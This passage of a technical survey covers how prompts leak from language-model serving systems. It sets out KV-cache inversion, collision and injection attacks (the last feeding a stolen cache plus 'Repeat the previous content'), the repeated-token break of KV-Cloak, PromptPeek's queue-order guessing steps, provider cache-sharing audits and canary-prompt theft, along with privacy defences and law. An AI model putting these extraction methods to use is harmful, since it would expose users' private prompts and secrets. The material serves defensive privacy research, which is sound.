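where d is the length of a key. It then averages the values using these weights. Each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens but not their queries, so the model keeps only the keys and values. In Llama-3.1-8B, they come to 65,536 numbers per token, or about 1.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens at 16 bits per number.

Caches of this size soon fill a graphics processor's memory, so services often move them to ordinary memory or disk. Some services also process the prompt on one machine and generate the answer on another, so they have to send the cache between machines. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Shadow in the Cache* that services usually encrypt the user's connection but not the cache, because encrypting gigabytes of data would slow the reply. Even services that run the model in a trusted execution environment (hardware that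 hides a computation from the machine's owner) may keep the cache outside it to serve more users.

Services also reuse caches between requests. With causal attention, two prompts that begin with the same words have the same keys and values up to the first difference. If one user asks "Imagine you are an IT expert and tell me how to install Windows" and another asks the same about Linux, the server only has to process the last word of the second question. This saves money. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 cost $8 normally and $0.20 when they come from the cache.

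Storing and reusing caches create separate leaks. Someone who can read the server's memory, disk or internal network can reconstruct prompts from the cached values. An ordinary customer can't read those values, but may notice that a reply came unusually fast, which suggests that an earlier prompt began with the same text as their own.

### Reading the cache

Luo, Shao and colleagues tested three ways to recover a prompt from its cache, using 1,000 real chatbot prompts and seven models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They scored the results with BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning and gives 1 for a perfect match.

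The inversion attack undoes the multiplication that produced the values. If v = xW and the matrix W has an inverse, then x = vW⁻¹. In the first layer, x comes directly from a token's embedding, so the attacker can look up the token. The attack recovered prompts perfectly from the first layer of the original Llama-7B but produced gibberish from deeper layers, where x also depends on earlier tokens.

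Newer models use shorter keys and values to save memory. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, turns 4,096 numbers into 1,024, so the equation has many solutions and the inversion attack fails. This gives little protection, though, because an attacker can compute the first-layer value of every token in the vocabulary and see which one matches the cached value.

The collision attack is a version of the token-by-token search that compares keys or values instead of activations. It needs the cache from only one layer, which can be deep in the model. The attacker tests likely tokens in batches of 256 and accepts one if its distance from the stolen cache is more than three standard deviations below the batch average. When the attacker had the model's exact weights, the attack scored between 0.45 and 0.92, depending on the model and layer.

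Most of the errors probably come from the acceptance rule. About 0.13 percent of wrong tokens pass it by chance, so if the right token is 64th on the list, the attack has an 8 percent chance of accepting a wrong one first. When Luo, Shao and colleagues set the threshold using caches of known text, the scores rose to at least 0.98 in every layer they tested.

They also attacked a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B using only the public weights from before the fine-tuning. The improved attack scored 0.89 on the first layer, 0.76 on the last and only 0.26 on a middle one, but an attacker with the whole cache could use the first layer. Using Llama-7B's weights to attack Llama-2-7B, which Meta had trained separately, failed completely.

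In the injection attack by Luo, Shao and colleagues, the attacker loads the stolen cache into their own copy of the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content." The model treats the cache as the conversation so far and often repeats or paraphrases it. The average score was only 0.58, but the attack takes a single run. It requires the cache from all layers. The researchers argue that it would also work when a server has deleted part of the cache to save space, although the deletion would disrupt an exact search.

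When AI agents pass each other caches instead of text, a recipient with the same model could probably read everything in the sender's context, including parts the sender would have left out of a written message.

### How a repeated word defeated KV-Cloak

Luo, Shao and colleagues designed a defence called KV-Cloak, which scrambles the cache before it leaves the protected part of the server. It works on blocks of, typically, 16 tokens. If V holds the 16 values of a block, one per row, the published code stores

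C = S P (V M + A)

Here, M mixes the numbers within each row, A adds a marker of large numbers to one row, P shuffles the rows, and S mixes the rows with one another. KV-Cloak draws a new shuffle P for every block but keeps S, M and A the same across requests. To use the cache, the server undoes S and M, finds the marker and subtracts it. The server can leave the rows shuffled because attention adds up the values, which works in any order, and each key already contains its position.

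KV-Cloak's security argument relies on the number of ways to shuffle 16 rows, which is 16!, or about 21 trillion. In its designers' tests, all three attacks scored below 0.1. KV-Cloak added about 15 milliseconds per gigabyte, compared with about 3,000 for standard AES encryption.

In *When Shuffling Fails* (November 2026), Yi, Cheng and colleagues broke KV-Cloak with a prompt that repeats a single token. In the first layer, every copy of a token has the same value, so shuffling the copies changes nothing. Luo, Shao and colleagues had foreseen this problem and added the marker partly to solve it. But if all the other rows are identical, a shuffle can change only the marker's position, which leaves 16 possible results.

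A block of three tokens shows how this helps the attacker. Suppose the tokens a, b and c have the values 1, 2 and 4, and the marker adds 100 to the first row. The block "a, b, c" becomes 101, 2, 4, which a shuffle can put in six orders. The block "b, b, b" becomes 102, 2, 2, which has only three. Subtracting one of these three orders from another, such as (102, 2, 2) − (2, 102, 2) = (100, −100, 0), cancels the token's value and leaves only the marker.

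In KV-Cloak, the difference between two such blocks is

Cᵢ − Cⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ)aᵀ

where a is the marker and sᵢ is column i of the secret matrix S. By comparing all 16 versions, the attacker can work out the marker and the columns of S. They also know which token they sent, so they can compare its normal value with the scrambled one to find M. One token is enough because M only rotates pairs of numbers, and a single known pair reveals each angle.

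The attacker can collect all 16 versions from one long prompt, because each block gets its own shuffle. In Yi and colleagues' tests with 100 different sets of secrets, a 1,024-token prompt was long enough in 60 cases and a 2,048-token prompt in all 100. The calculation then took less than two seconds.

After this preparation, the attacker can unscramble other people's blocks and match each row against a table of first-layer values for the whole vocabulary. Yi and colleagues tested this on 3,000 real chatbot prompts and eleven models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and recovered every token in every complete block. The attack also worked on caches from a running instance of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models.

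The attacker learns which tokens are in each block and how often each occurs, but not their order. Yi and colleagues used a language model to guess the order in 602 prompts. It put only 29 percent of tokens in the right position and reconstructed one prompt perfectly. They emphasise that the reconstructions had a similarity of 0.947 to the originals, but random orderings of the same tokens scored 0.817, so most of that similarity comes from the tokens rather than their order.

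The tokens can reveal a secret even without their order. Yi and colleagues wrote 100 test requests containing made-up passwords, card numbers, names and other sensitive values. The attacker knew the rest of the request and had a list of 100 candidates that included the right one. The program identified the right value 97.5 percent of the time, counting ties as partial successes. All five ties involved candidates made of the same tokens in a different order.

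This is much easier than discovering an unknown password. But an attacker who knows the rest of the request can remove the known tokens, leaving only those of the secret. If a password is four different tokens in one block, for example, only 24 orders are possible.

The attack requires permission to send prompts, access to the stored blocks, and a victim whose cache uses the same secrets as the attacker's. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services would meet the last condition. When they changed the secrets, the attacker's old calculation recovered only 0.4 percent of the tokens, but a new test prompt brought recovery back to 100 percent.

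Using new secrets for every request would stop this attack, but other attacks might exploit different patterns that the scrambling preserves. Yi and colleagues therefore recommend authenticated encryption. With a fresh starting value for each message, standard encryption makes even repeated text look random. An authentication tag shows whether someone has altered the data or swapped it for another user's. Their prototype, VeilKV, reproduced the unprotected model's output exactly and rejected all 493,640 attempts to tamper with or misuse a cache.

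But VeilKV is slow. For prompts of 512 to 767 tokens on Llama-3.1-8B, it took a median of 555 milliseconds to protect the cache and 494 to restore it, compared with about 33 and 52 for KV-Cloak. VeilKV's times work out to roughly three seconds per gigabyte, close to the AES figure in *Shadow in the Cache*. Much of the delay comes from copying data to the main processor for encryption. Yi and colleagues also stored the cache as 32-bit numbers, and using 16-bit numbers would halve its size. Encryption protects the cache only in storage and in transit, since the server must decrypt it before the model can use it.

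KV-Cloak's accuracy is also in dispute. Luo, Shao and colleagues found practically no change in scores on two standard benchmarks. Yi and colleagues ran a stricter test with 16-bit numbers, in which the protected model's predictions stayed within a set tolerance of the original's in only about 1 percent of checks. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the security flaw on 17 November 2026. Repeated tokens also greatly reduced the number of distinguishable row orders in two schemes that shuffle other activations.

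### Learning from a reply's speed or order

An attacker who can't read the cache can still test guesses about its contents. They send a prompt that begins with the text they suspect another user sent. If the service has that text in a shared cache, it skips part of the work and replies sooner. The attacker needs an ordinary account but not the model weights. Song, Pang and colleagues used these differences in response time to recover prompts token by token in a controlled setting (*The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, 2024).

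Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, found a clearer signal in the order of the replies. They attacked SGLang, a serving program that gives priority to waiting requests that share the most text with the cache. Suppose a victim has sent "Imagine you are an IT expert" and the attacker already knows the first three words. Their attack, PromptPeek, finds the next word as follows:

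1. The attacker sends many copies of a dummy request, "Imagine you are %". The first copies keep the server busy and put this text in the cache, while the rest wait in the queue.
2. The attacker sends guesses such as "Imagine you are a", "Imagine you are an" and "Imagine you are the", followed by more dummies.
3. The server sorts the queue. The dummies and the correct guess, "an", each match four words in the cache, while the wrong guesses match only three.
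4. The reply to "Imagine you are an" arrives between the two groups of dummies, and the replies to the wrong guesses arrive after them.

The attacker uses their own language model to suggest likely words, and requests one-token replies to save time and memory. In tests on Llama-2-13B, Wu and colleagues report a 95 percent success rate when the attacker knew nothing about the prompt. The rate was 99 percent when the attacker knew the template and wanted the user's details, and 98 percent when they knew the details and wanted the template.

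These rates count partly recovered prompts as successes. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 short instructions and 120 of 153 prompts that assigned the model a role, but only 56 of 180 prompts from a commercial marketplace. The marketplace prompts contained emojis, typos and unusual formatting, which made the next token hard to predict.

More than 90 percent of tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but rare ones could take thousands. Without background knowledge, the attacker needed 4,093 requests to find "Frank" in a question about the Frankish Kingdom. Whole prompts took between about 1,500 and 4,800 requests on average, not counting dummy requests. The attacker needed far fewer requests when the prompt's template was known. For a diet and exercise plan, 60 requests were enough to recover the user's sex, age, weight and height.

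Wu and colleagues ran PromptPeek on their own server with one graphics processor. A public service spreads requests over many machines, so the attacker's guess may not reach the machine that holds the victim's cache. Heavy traffic also makes the attack harder, because the server deletes old caches sooner. In their simulation, the attack recovered less text once there were more than 200 active users. Wu and colleagues reported the problem to SGLang's developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance. By the time they published, ByteDance had acknowledged the problem, and Wu and colleagues were discussing changes with SGLang's developers.

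vLLM makes guessing harder by storing the cache in blocks of 16 tokens. Luo, Shao and colleagues argue that this makes such attacks infeasible, since an attacker would have to guess a whole block at once, and there are about 10⁸⁰ possible blocks. But this assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the text. If only the diagnosis varies in a standard letter, they may need to test just a few hundred versions.

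### What audits of commercial services found

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024 to find out which ones shared caches between users. One account sent the same prompt between one and 25 times. The prompt was 5,000 random letters, which ruled out an accidental match with a real customer's prompt. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 95 percent, and the researchers measured how long the first token of the reply took to arrive. They compared 250 of these times with 250 for completely new prompts.

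The researchers detected caching at eight providers. Seven of them let unrelated customers share a cache: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the sharing affected a text-embedding model. OpenAI's chat model and Anthropic's model shared caches only within an organisation, as the companies' documentation said. After the researchers reported the results, at least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding service before the paper came out.

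Gu, Li and colleagues could not recover unknown text from these services. One extra cached token changed the response time too little to detect reliably, and repeating a measurement did not help because the first attempt put the attacker's own guess in the cache. The timing signal also disappeared for short prompts. Timing would have worked best for confirming a long guess, such as checking whether another customer was using a particular leaked document.

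Some services now report how many tokens came from the cache so that customers can check their bills, which makes timing unnecessary. The count is harmless if the customer's own earlier requests created the cache, but it reveals information about other customers' prompts when customers share a cache. Sharing can still happen through intermediaries that resell access to several companies' models.

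Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied these intermediaries in *KeyPooling*. Many give each customer a separate account but forward everyone's requests through one account at the model provider, so the provider treats them as a single customer and lets them share a cache. Sun and colleagues tested five open-source programs for running such a service, and none gave customers separate provider accounts by default. When customers shared a provider account, all five let one customer detect another's cached prompts at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

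On OpenRouter, a large commercial intermediary, they found the same leak for 12 of 28 models, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic. On one route, they recovered eight consecutive tokens of a test prompt they had planted. Each step required an exact token count and a cache that survived many requests, so the recovery would probably not work on most routes.

The attacker also needs a known opening that is long enough for the provider to cache. Coding assistants supply one, because they put thousands of tokens of public instructions before the user's request. Sun and colleagues examined 17 public openings from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and the fixed part of each was at least 1,559 tokens long. The minimum length for caching on Anthropic's newest models is 512 tokens.

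### What isolation costs

Anthropic says that different organisations never share caches, which by default last five minutes after their most recent use. An older version of Anthropic's caching page, *Prompt Caching (beta)*, also described separation by organisation. According to Sun and colleagues, Anthropic now separates caches by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, when customers use its service directly. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, caches are still separated by organisation, as they are at OpenAI.

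These rules protect an intermediary's customers from one another only if the intermediary also separates them. An Anthropic organisation can have at most 100 workspaces, so an intermediary with more than 100 customers can't give each one its own. It can instead add a secret label to each customer's requests, so that only requests with the same label share a cache. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) notes that vLLM has supported such labels since version 0.9, through a field called `cache_salt`.

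Giving each user a separate cache stops this leak between users, but the server then has to process shared text again for each user. Chu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, found that this reprocessing increased the wait for the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 percent on Llama-2-13B and by 8.3 to 38.9 percent on Llama-2-70B.

*CachePrune* (2026) warns that keeping users' caches completely separate would remove much of the benefit of caching. Gu, Li and colleagues expected the loss to be small, because unrelated people rarely write long prompts that begin the same way. But many applications put the same instructions before every user's message. In one collection of chatbot conversations that Chu and colleagues examined, the reuse rate was 25 percent between users and only 7 percent within one user's requests.

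A cheaper option is to share the cache for public instructions and separate everything after them. Sun and colleagues estimated from 5,713 recorded requests that this would raise costs by 1.7 to 2.5 percent. The application has to mark where the private text begins, since any private text before that point would remain in the shared cache. Chu and colleagues propose software that detects the sensitive parts, but any private detail it misses could still leak.

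To prevent both leaks, a service needs to isolate customers' caches from each other and encrypt them. Isolation doesn't protect against an operator or intruder who can read the stored numbers, and encryption doesn't hide faster replies if customers still share a cache.

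## What does pooling many users' activations add to the risk?

A cache may last only minutes, but a company that collects activations to study its model or build a misuse detector has reason to keep them for years. If it pools all its users' raw activations in one store, a thief who copies the store can recover whole prompts. If it instead uses the activations to train a detector or another shared model, that model can reveal whose data helped to train it. If it publishes only averages across users, an average can still reveal one person's contribution when the group is small or gains or loses one member.

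### One store for everyone

Pooling increases the damage that one theft or one dishonest employee can do. If a service stores activations, an intruder gets everything collected so far, whereas a service that discards them after each reply exposes only what passes through during the intrusion. Pooling does not make a single prompt easier to recover for an attacker who has the model's weights, because token-by-token search uses only the activations of the prompt under attack.

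A leak of plain prompts gives an idea of the scale. Cybernews' *Millions could be exposed as AI chatbots spill data* describes an unprotected server belonging to Vyro AI, which makes the apps ImagineArt, Chatly and Chatbotx. The server exposed 116 gigabytes of logs covering only two to seven days, including users' prompts and credentials that could let a stranger take over their accounts.

Activations take up far more space than text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activation for one token at one layer takes up 8,192 bytes at 16 bits per number, whereas a token of English text is about four characters long. The search needs only one layer, so a thief would have to copy about 2,000 times as much data as the text itself, which takes longer and is easier to notice.

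After stealing the activations, a thief can recover the prompts on their own machines. Thomas and colleagues needed about two minutes to recover a 50-token prompt from Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, a million such prompts would take one machine almost four years, or a hundred machines two weeks.

Someone who steals a copy of the activations can also keep it and use better attacks as they appear. The 2020 optimisation attack recovered almost nothing from Llama-7B, but five years later Qu and colleagues recovered most of the text from a much larger model. A company that had tested its store only against the older attack would have thought it safe, and it could not recall copies that others had already made.

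Prompts that begin with the same text share the activations for that text, so some of the attacker's work covers many users at once. If an application puts the same instructions before every customer's message, the attacker needs to recover them only once. The attacker can also compare activations to find which users began with the same text, without inverting any of them. An attacker who suspects that people pasted in a certain leaked document can run it through the model once and search the store for everyone whose prompt starts with it. These shortcuts follow from how causal attention works, not from an experiment on a store.

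A store can also help an attacker who doesn't know the model's weights. If the company deletes some prompts but keeps others beside their activations, the attacker can train an inverter on the remaining pairs. The remaining prompts were written by the same kind of people about the same subjects as the deleted ones, and Dong and colleagues' inverter did much better on prompts that resembled its training text. For example, if a clinic deletes the prompts of patients who ask it to but keeps everyone's activations, the other patients' prompts could help an attacker recover the deleted ones. That leaked pairs would help is an inference, because Dong and colleagues trained on public datasets.

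An attacker can also combine texts from the same account. One prompt might mention an employer, another a child's school and a third a diagnosis. Removing the user's name may not keep them anonymous. In 2006, the internet company AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with a number in place of each name. Reporters at the *New York Times* identified one user, Thelma Arnold, from her searches. Texts recovered from activations should carry the same risk.

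Qu, Thomas, Dong, Nikolaou and their colleagues all tested their attacks on prompts they had run through models themselves, not on a company's store of customer activations. Their recovery rates show how well inversion works when conditions favor the attacker. A company's store might lack some token positions, hold compressed activations or come from a model whose weights are secret.

### Two million planted secrets

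A store is dangerous only if someone breaks in or misuses their access. The best recent evidence about these risks concerns plain prompts. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports an experiment by the cybersecurity company Dragos, where Moore is chief research officer. His team sent AI services about two million prompts containing unique bait and watched for anyone who used the bait.

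According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the bait included web links and working keys to empty accounts on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have seen that prompt or a copy. The team could trace each use to the model, intermediary and privacy setting involved.

The team found attackers stealing data from three companies that run models for others. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest case, the attacker took a couple of hundred keys, including every bait key the team had sent that company during a few short periods in late October. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* points out that the company was processing real customers' requests alongside the bait, so the attacker almost certainly copied those too.

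Some prompts leaked without a break-in because sellers on an open marketplace for AI services switched on logging and read what customers sent. According to KBY Technologies, one person in France manually tried to log in to a remote machine with passwords from two of the prompts. The team also found that an unnamed Chinese AI lab opened the secret links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models between July and October. The lab opened the links in about two thirds of the requests marked for no data collection or "Zero Data Retention", a setting that is supposed to prevent storage. Someone posted one of these links in a workplace chat 24 days after the team sent it, so a copy of the prompt must have survived.

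OpenRouter, the largest intermediary involved, removed three providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's access point for one model. It announced this in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) and said the tests showed no breach of its own systems. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names the removed companies as Together AI, Phala and Novita. That identification is uncertain, because *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that OpenRouter had not named them as of 1 December.

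The experiment shows that outsiders and insiders read data that customers believed nobody kept. It doesn't establish a breach rate, because the published accounts omit how many providers the team tested. It also could not detect anyone who copied prompts without using the bait.

Storing activations in place of text would not have prevented the largest theft. The stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, and Dragos concludes that the attacker copied them as they arrived. The provider would have needed the prompts as text before it could compute activations. ENTER.CO describes another case, in which an AI coding agent exposed a password on GitHub and an outsider used the password to download prompt samples that Together AI had stored in June and July. If those samples had been raw activations, the outsider would have needed an extra step to recover the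 prompts. The model weights for that step would have been available because Together AI was running open models.

### What an average gives away

Averaging can hide individual prompts, but not always. In the toy model from the token-by-token search, the tokens a, b and c have the codes 1, 2 and 4. Suppose two users each send one token and the company publishes the average code. Anyone who knows there are two users can double it to get the sum:

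| Tokens | a, a | a, b | b, b | a, c | b, c | c, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

The sums are all different, so each one identifies the pair of tokens. A sum of 5 means that one user sent a and the other sent c, although it doesn't show who sent which. With three users, a + a + c and b + b + b both give 6, so a sum of 6 doesn't identify the tokens, but the other eight possible sums still do.

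Coincidences like this should be much rarer with real activations, because thousands of numbers would have to match instead of one. The practical obstacle to recovering the prompts is the size of the search. With two users and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the first position alone has about 8.2 billion possible pairs of tokens, and the number grows rapidly with more users.

Subtraction avoids this search. Suppose four users have the codes 1, 2, 4 and 2, so their average is 2.25. If the company also published the average of the first three, 7/3, before the fourth user joined, then

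4 × 2.25 − 3 × 7/3 = 9 − 7 = 2

and the fourth user's token was b. With real activations, the attacker repeats the subtraction for every number in the list. If the company publishes a separate average for each position in the prompt, this gives the attacker the new user's complete set of activations, which they can then invert.

An average that a company updates regularly may expose one person's activations when that person joins or leaves the group. A minimum group size is weak protection because an attacker can create most of the group. If the company requires 100 users, the attacker can open 99 accounts and subtract those accounts' activations from the total, which leaves the other user's activations.

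Rounding makes the subtraction less reliable in large groups. If the company publishes averages to three decimal places, each may be off by up to 0.0005. Multiplying the averages by the group sizes enlarges these errors, so for n users the result can be off by up to (2n − 1) × 0.0005. That is 0.0035 for four users but almost 1 for 1,000, which is nearly enough to turn b into a.

### Hiding the contributions and blurring the result

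Secure aggregation lets a company compute a sum without seeing any user's contribution. In a common version, each pair of users agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to their contribution and the other subtracts. Suppose three users have the codes 1, 2 and 4. The first and second agree on 5, the first and third on 3, and the second and third on 7. They send

- 1 + 5 + 3 = 9
- 2 − 5 + 7 = 4
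- 4 − 3 − 7 = −6

The company adds these messages and gets 7, the same as 1 + 2 + 4. Real protocols choose the random numbers from a much larger range and use arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, as hours do on a clock, so a single message reveals nothing about the contribution inside it.

With this method, the company never has a store of raw activations for an intruder to steal. But the sum is still exact, so if the fourth user joins and the group repeats the protocol, subtracting the old sum of 7 from the new sum of 9 still gives that user's code, 2.

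Differential privacy limits what the published result reveals. Let D and D′ be two sets of data that differ only in one person's contribution. A method M that adds random noise satisfies the definition if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy, because one person's data then has less effect on what the company is likely to publish.

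In the toy example, the codes range from 1 to 4, so replacing one of the four codes can change the average by at most 3/4. The standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 0.75/ε. For three users, the largest possible change is 1, so the scale is 1/ε. If the company uses ε = 1 and an attacker estimates the fourth user's code from the two noisy averages, the error has a standard deviation of 6. That is twice the whole range of the codes, so the attacker learns little about the fourth user.

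With a million users, the noise scale falls to 0.000003, and the noise hardly affects the average. Real activations need more noise because one person can change thousands of numbers at once. The protection also weakens as the company publishes more results about the same people. Someone who appears in two averages, each with ε = 1, has a weaker combined guarantee of ε = 2.

If the company adds the noise only when it publishes, an intruder can still steal its exact copy of the activations. Secure aggregation can prevent this, and differential privacy protects against subtraction. A company that wants protection from both its own staff and the readers of its statistics needs both.

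### What a shared model reveals about its contributors

Some misuse detectors are little more than averages. A common type takes the average activation of harmful prompts and subtracts the average activation of harmless ones. The resulting list of numbers, w, marks a direction, and the detector measures how far a new prompt's activation lies along it. Suppose the company had n harmful prompts and adds one more, with activation x, which changes w to w′. If m was the old harmful average and the harmless average stays the same, then

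x − m = (n + 1)(w′ − w)

Anyone who has both versions can therefore calculate how the new prompt's activation differed from the old harmful average. If they also know that average, they can calculate the activation itself.

A neural network does not allow such a simple calculation, but it can still reveal who contributed to it. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (Abascal, Berrios and colleagues, 2025) studies networks shared by several learning tasks. A task can be a subject, such as recognising questions about Python, or a person, such as someone whose phone learns to label their photos. Each task may have too little data to train a good network alone, so the tasks share one network, trained on their combined data, that turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each task has its own small classifier at the end of the network.

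The attacker can send inputs to the shared network and see the embeddings, and wants to know whether the network was trained on a particular person's data. Abascal and colleagues distinguish a strong attacker, who has some of that person's training examples, from a weak one, who has only examples from that person that weren't used in training.

They first analyse a simpler case in which the company publishes an average. There are T people with N examples each, and every example is a list of d numbers. The people's own averages vary around the population average μ̄ with variance σ̄², and each person's examples vary around that person's average with variance σ². The attacker takes the published average μ̂ and the average μ_B of their own examples, and calculates

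z = ⟨μ̂ − μ̄, μ_B − μ̄⟩

The brackets mean that the attacker multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The score z is high if the published average deviates from the population in the same direction as the person does. For someone who did not contribute, its expected value is zero. For someone who did, it is

- (d/T)(σ̄² + σ²/N) for the strong attacker
- (d/T)σ̄² for the weak attacker

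The second value is positive too, so a person can be detectable even if the attacker has never seen the data they contributed.

Random variation can still hide the signal. Abascal and colleagues simulated 256 people, with eight examples per person and 256 numbers per example, and gave the attacker four examples. If both variances are 1, their formulas give an expected score of about 1.1 for the strong attacker and 1 for the weak one, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 for people who did not contribute, so many individual guesses would be wrong. But the ratio of signal to noise grows in proportion to √(d/T), where d is the count of numbers per example and T is the number of people. With 4,096 numbers, the length of a Llama-3.1-8B activation, the ratio would be four times as high for the same number of people. This is only a rough guide, because it assumes that the numbers vary independently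 and that the attacker knows the population average. Still, a few hundred contributors may be too few to hide one person in an average of such long lists.

Abascal and colleagues then attacked trained networks, using images including celebrity photos and texts from Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions. Embeddings of examples from the same task tend to depend on one another. One attack measures how much the embeddings vary, and the other how similar each pair is. As few as four examples were enough, and each test took about a tenth of a second on one graphics card. Both the weak and the strong attacker could detect participation, but having the actual training examples gave a considerable advantage.

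These attacks reveal only whether someone's data was in the training set, not the text itself. That is still sensitive if, for example, everyone in the set was a patient at an addiction clinic. The language experiments used small versions of BERT, so we can only infer that a misuse detector trained on a large model's activations would leak in the same way.

### What companies gain from pooling

Pooling can improve misuse detectors because serious misuse is rare. If one prompt in 100,000 asks for help with a certain kind of attack, a company with a million prompts has about ten examples. Ten such companies together would have about 100. A pool can also reveal someone who spreads a harmful project over several accounts, each of which looks harmless alone.

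The averaging example of Abascal and colleagues shows the statistical benefit. The variance of the shared estimate, for each number in the list, is

σ̄²/T + σ²/(NT)

so it falls as more people contribute. A larger T also makes each person harder to detect in the average. A raw store has no such advantage for privacy, because every additional person is one more whose prompts a thief can recover.

Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside models, also benefit from large collections. Rare behaviour may not appear in a small sample, and activations from real conversations can show problems that don't appear with invented prompts. Sharing a collection also means other researchers don't have to run a large model again.

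Detectors that read activations can need very little computation, since the model has already computed their input. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found that small detectors performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the computation. They trained these detectors on synthetic text, and the detectors also worked on real conversations. A company can therefore get at least some of the benefit without storing its customers' activations.

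A company has the least reason to store raw activations when it also keeps the prompts, because it can recompute the activations whenever it needs them and the prompts take up far less space. Deleting the prompts but keeping the activations does little to protect privacy.

### Are activations personal data?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that a system that stores or transmits activations is in effect handling the user's text. A company that deletes a prompt but keeps its activations still has the prompt's content.

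They contrast this with a July 2024 discussion paper in which Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's weights contain no personal data, because training turns texts into statistical relations between fragments of words. Storing a model would therefore not count as processing personal data, and people could not demand that a company correct or delete information inside it.

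The two positions are compatible because weights are the model's fixed parameters, whereas activations come from a particular prompt. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't show that anyone can recover training texts from weights, and the Hamburg paper accepts that people have rights over what goes into and comes out of an AI system. The paper therefore gives little support to a company that wants to treat stored activations as anonymous. Its view of weights is also not settled in Europe. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which represents the national authorities, said that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data is insignificant.

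The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025 is more relevant to activations. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the SRB could match the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) objected that the SRB had not told the commenters that Deloitte could receive their comments.

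The court decided three points under the data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data as the GDPR does. A personal opinion relates to the person who expresses it. Coded data may be personal data for some holders and not others, depending on whether the holder has means reasonably likely to identify the person. But the organisation that collects the data must judge its duty to inform people from its own position at the time of collection. The SRB therefore had to disclose that Deloitte would receive the comments, even if Deloitte could not identify anyone.

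The ruling did not concern activations, but by the same reasoning they are probably personal data for a company that can connect them to customers' accounts. If the company planned to give the activations to an outside auditor, it would have to tell its customers, whatever the auditor could do with them.

Whether the auditor holds personal data depends on its practical means of recovering prompts. If it has the weights and an activation for every token, it can recover a short prompt in minutes, and the prompt may contain a name or enough details to identify someone. An auditor with only a well-protected average has a much stronger argument that its data is anonymous. It is less clear how a court would treat an auditor that could invert the activations but has signed a contract not to. A store that was once anonymous could also become personal data as attacks improve, because the GDPR's recitals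 require holders to consider technological developments.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing this holder-by-holder test into the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not become personal data for one holder merely because a later recipient could identify the person. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers in February 2026 to reject the change. For activations, the change would matter most when an auditor without the model's weights passes activation files to someone who has the weights.

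## Do noise and compression hide the prompt?

A company that has to send or store activations could first add random noise to them, round the numbers or drop some of them. In most published tests, most of the prompt stayed recoverable unless the changes were strong enough to ruin the model's answers too. The attacker's task is easier because they only have to tell a known list of tokens apart, while the model's remaining layers have to compute an answer from the damaged numbers.

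### Why large noise can protect little

Suppose a device adds a random number, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 1, to each of the 8,192 numbers in an activation from Llama-65B. Together, these random numbers form a vector of length about √8,192, or 90. An attacker must choose between two tokens whose activations without noise are 4 apart. The noise vector is more than 20 times as long as that gap, so it looks as if the attacker can only guess.

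But nearly all of the noise is in directions that don't affect the choice between candidate tokens. For example, if an activation had just two numbers, the right token might give (0, 0) and the wrong one (4, 0). If noise turns the right activation into (1, 50), its squared distance is 1 + 2,500 = 2,501 to the right candidate and 9 + 2,500 = 2,509 to the wrong one. The 50 adds the same amount to both, so the right candidate is still closer. Noise causes a mistake only if it moves the activation more than halfway to the wrong candidate along the line between them.

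The noise along that line has standard deviation σ, however many numbers the activation contains. If the candidates are a distance D apart, the chance of choosing the wrong one is therefore

Q(D / 2σ)

where Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For D = 4 and σ = 1, this is Q(2), or 2.3 percent. The half-gap rule for SipIt promises nothing at this noise level, because it allows for the worst case, in which all the noise points towards the wrong token.

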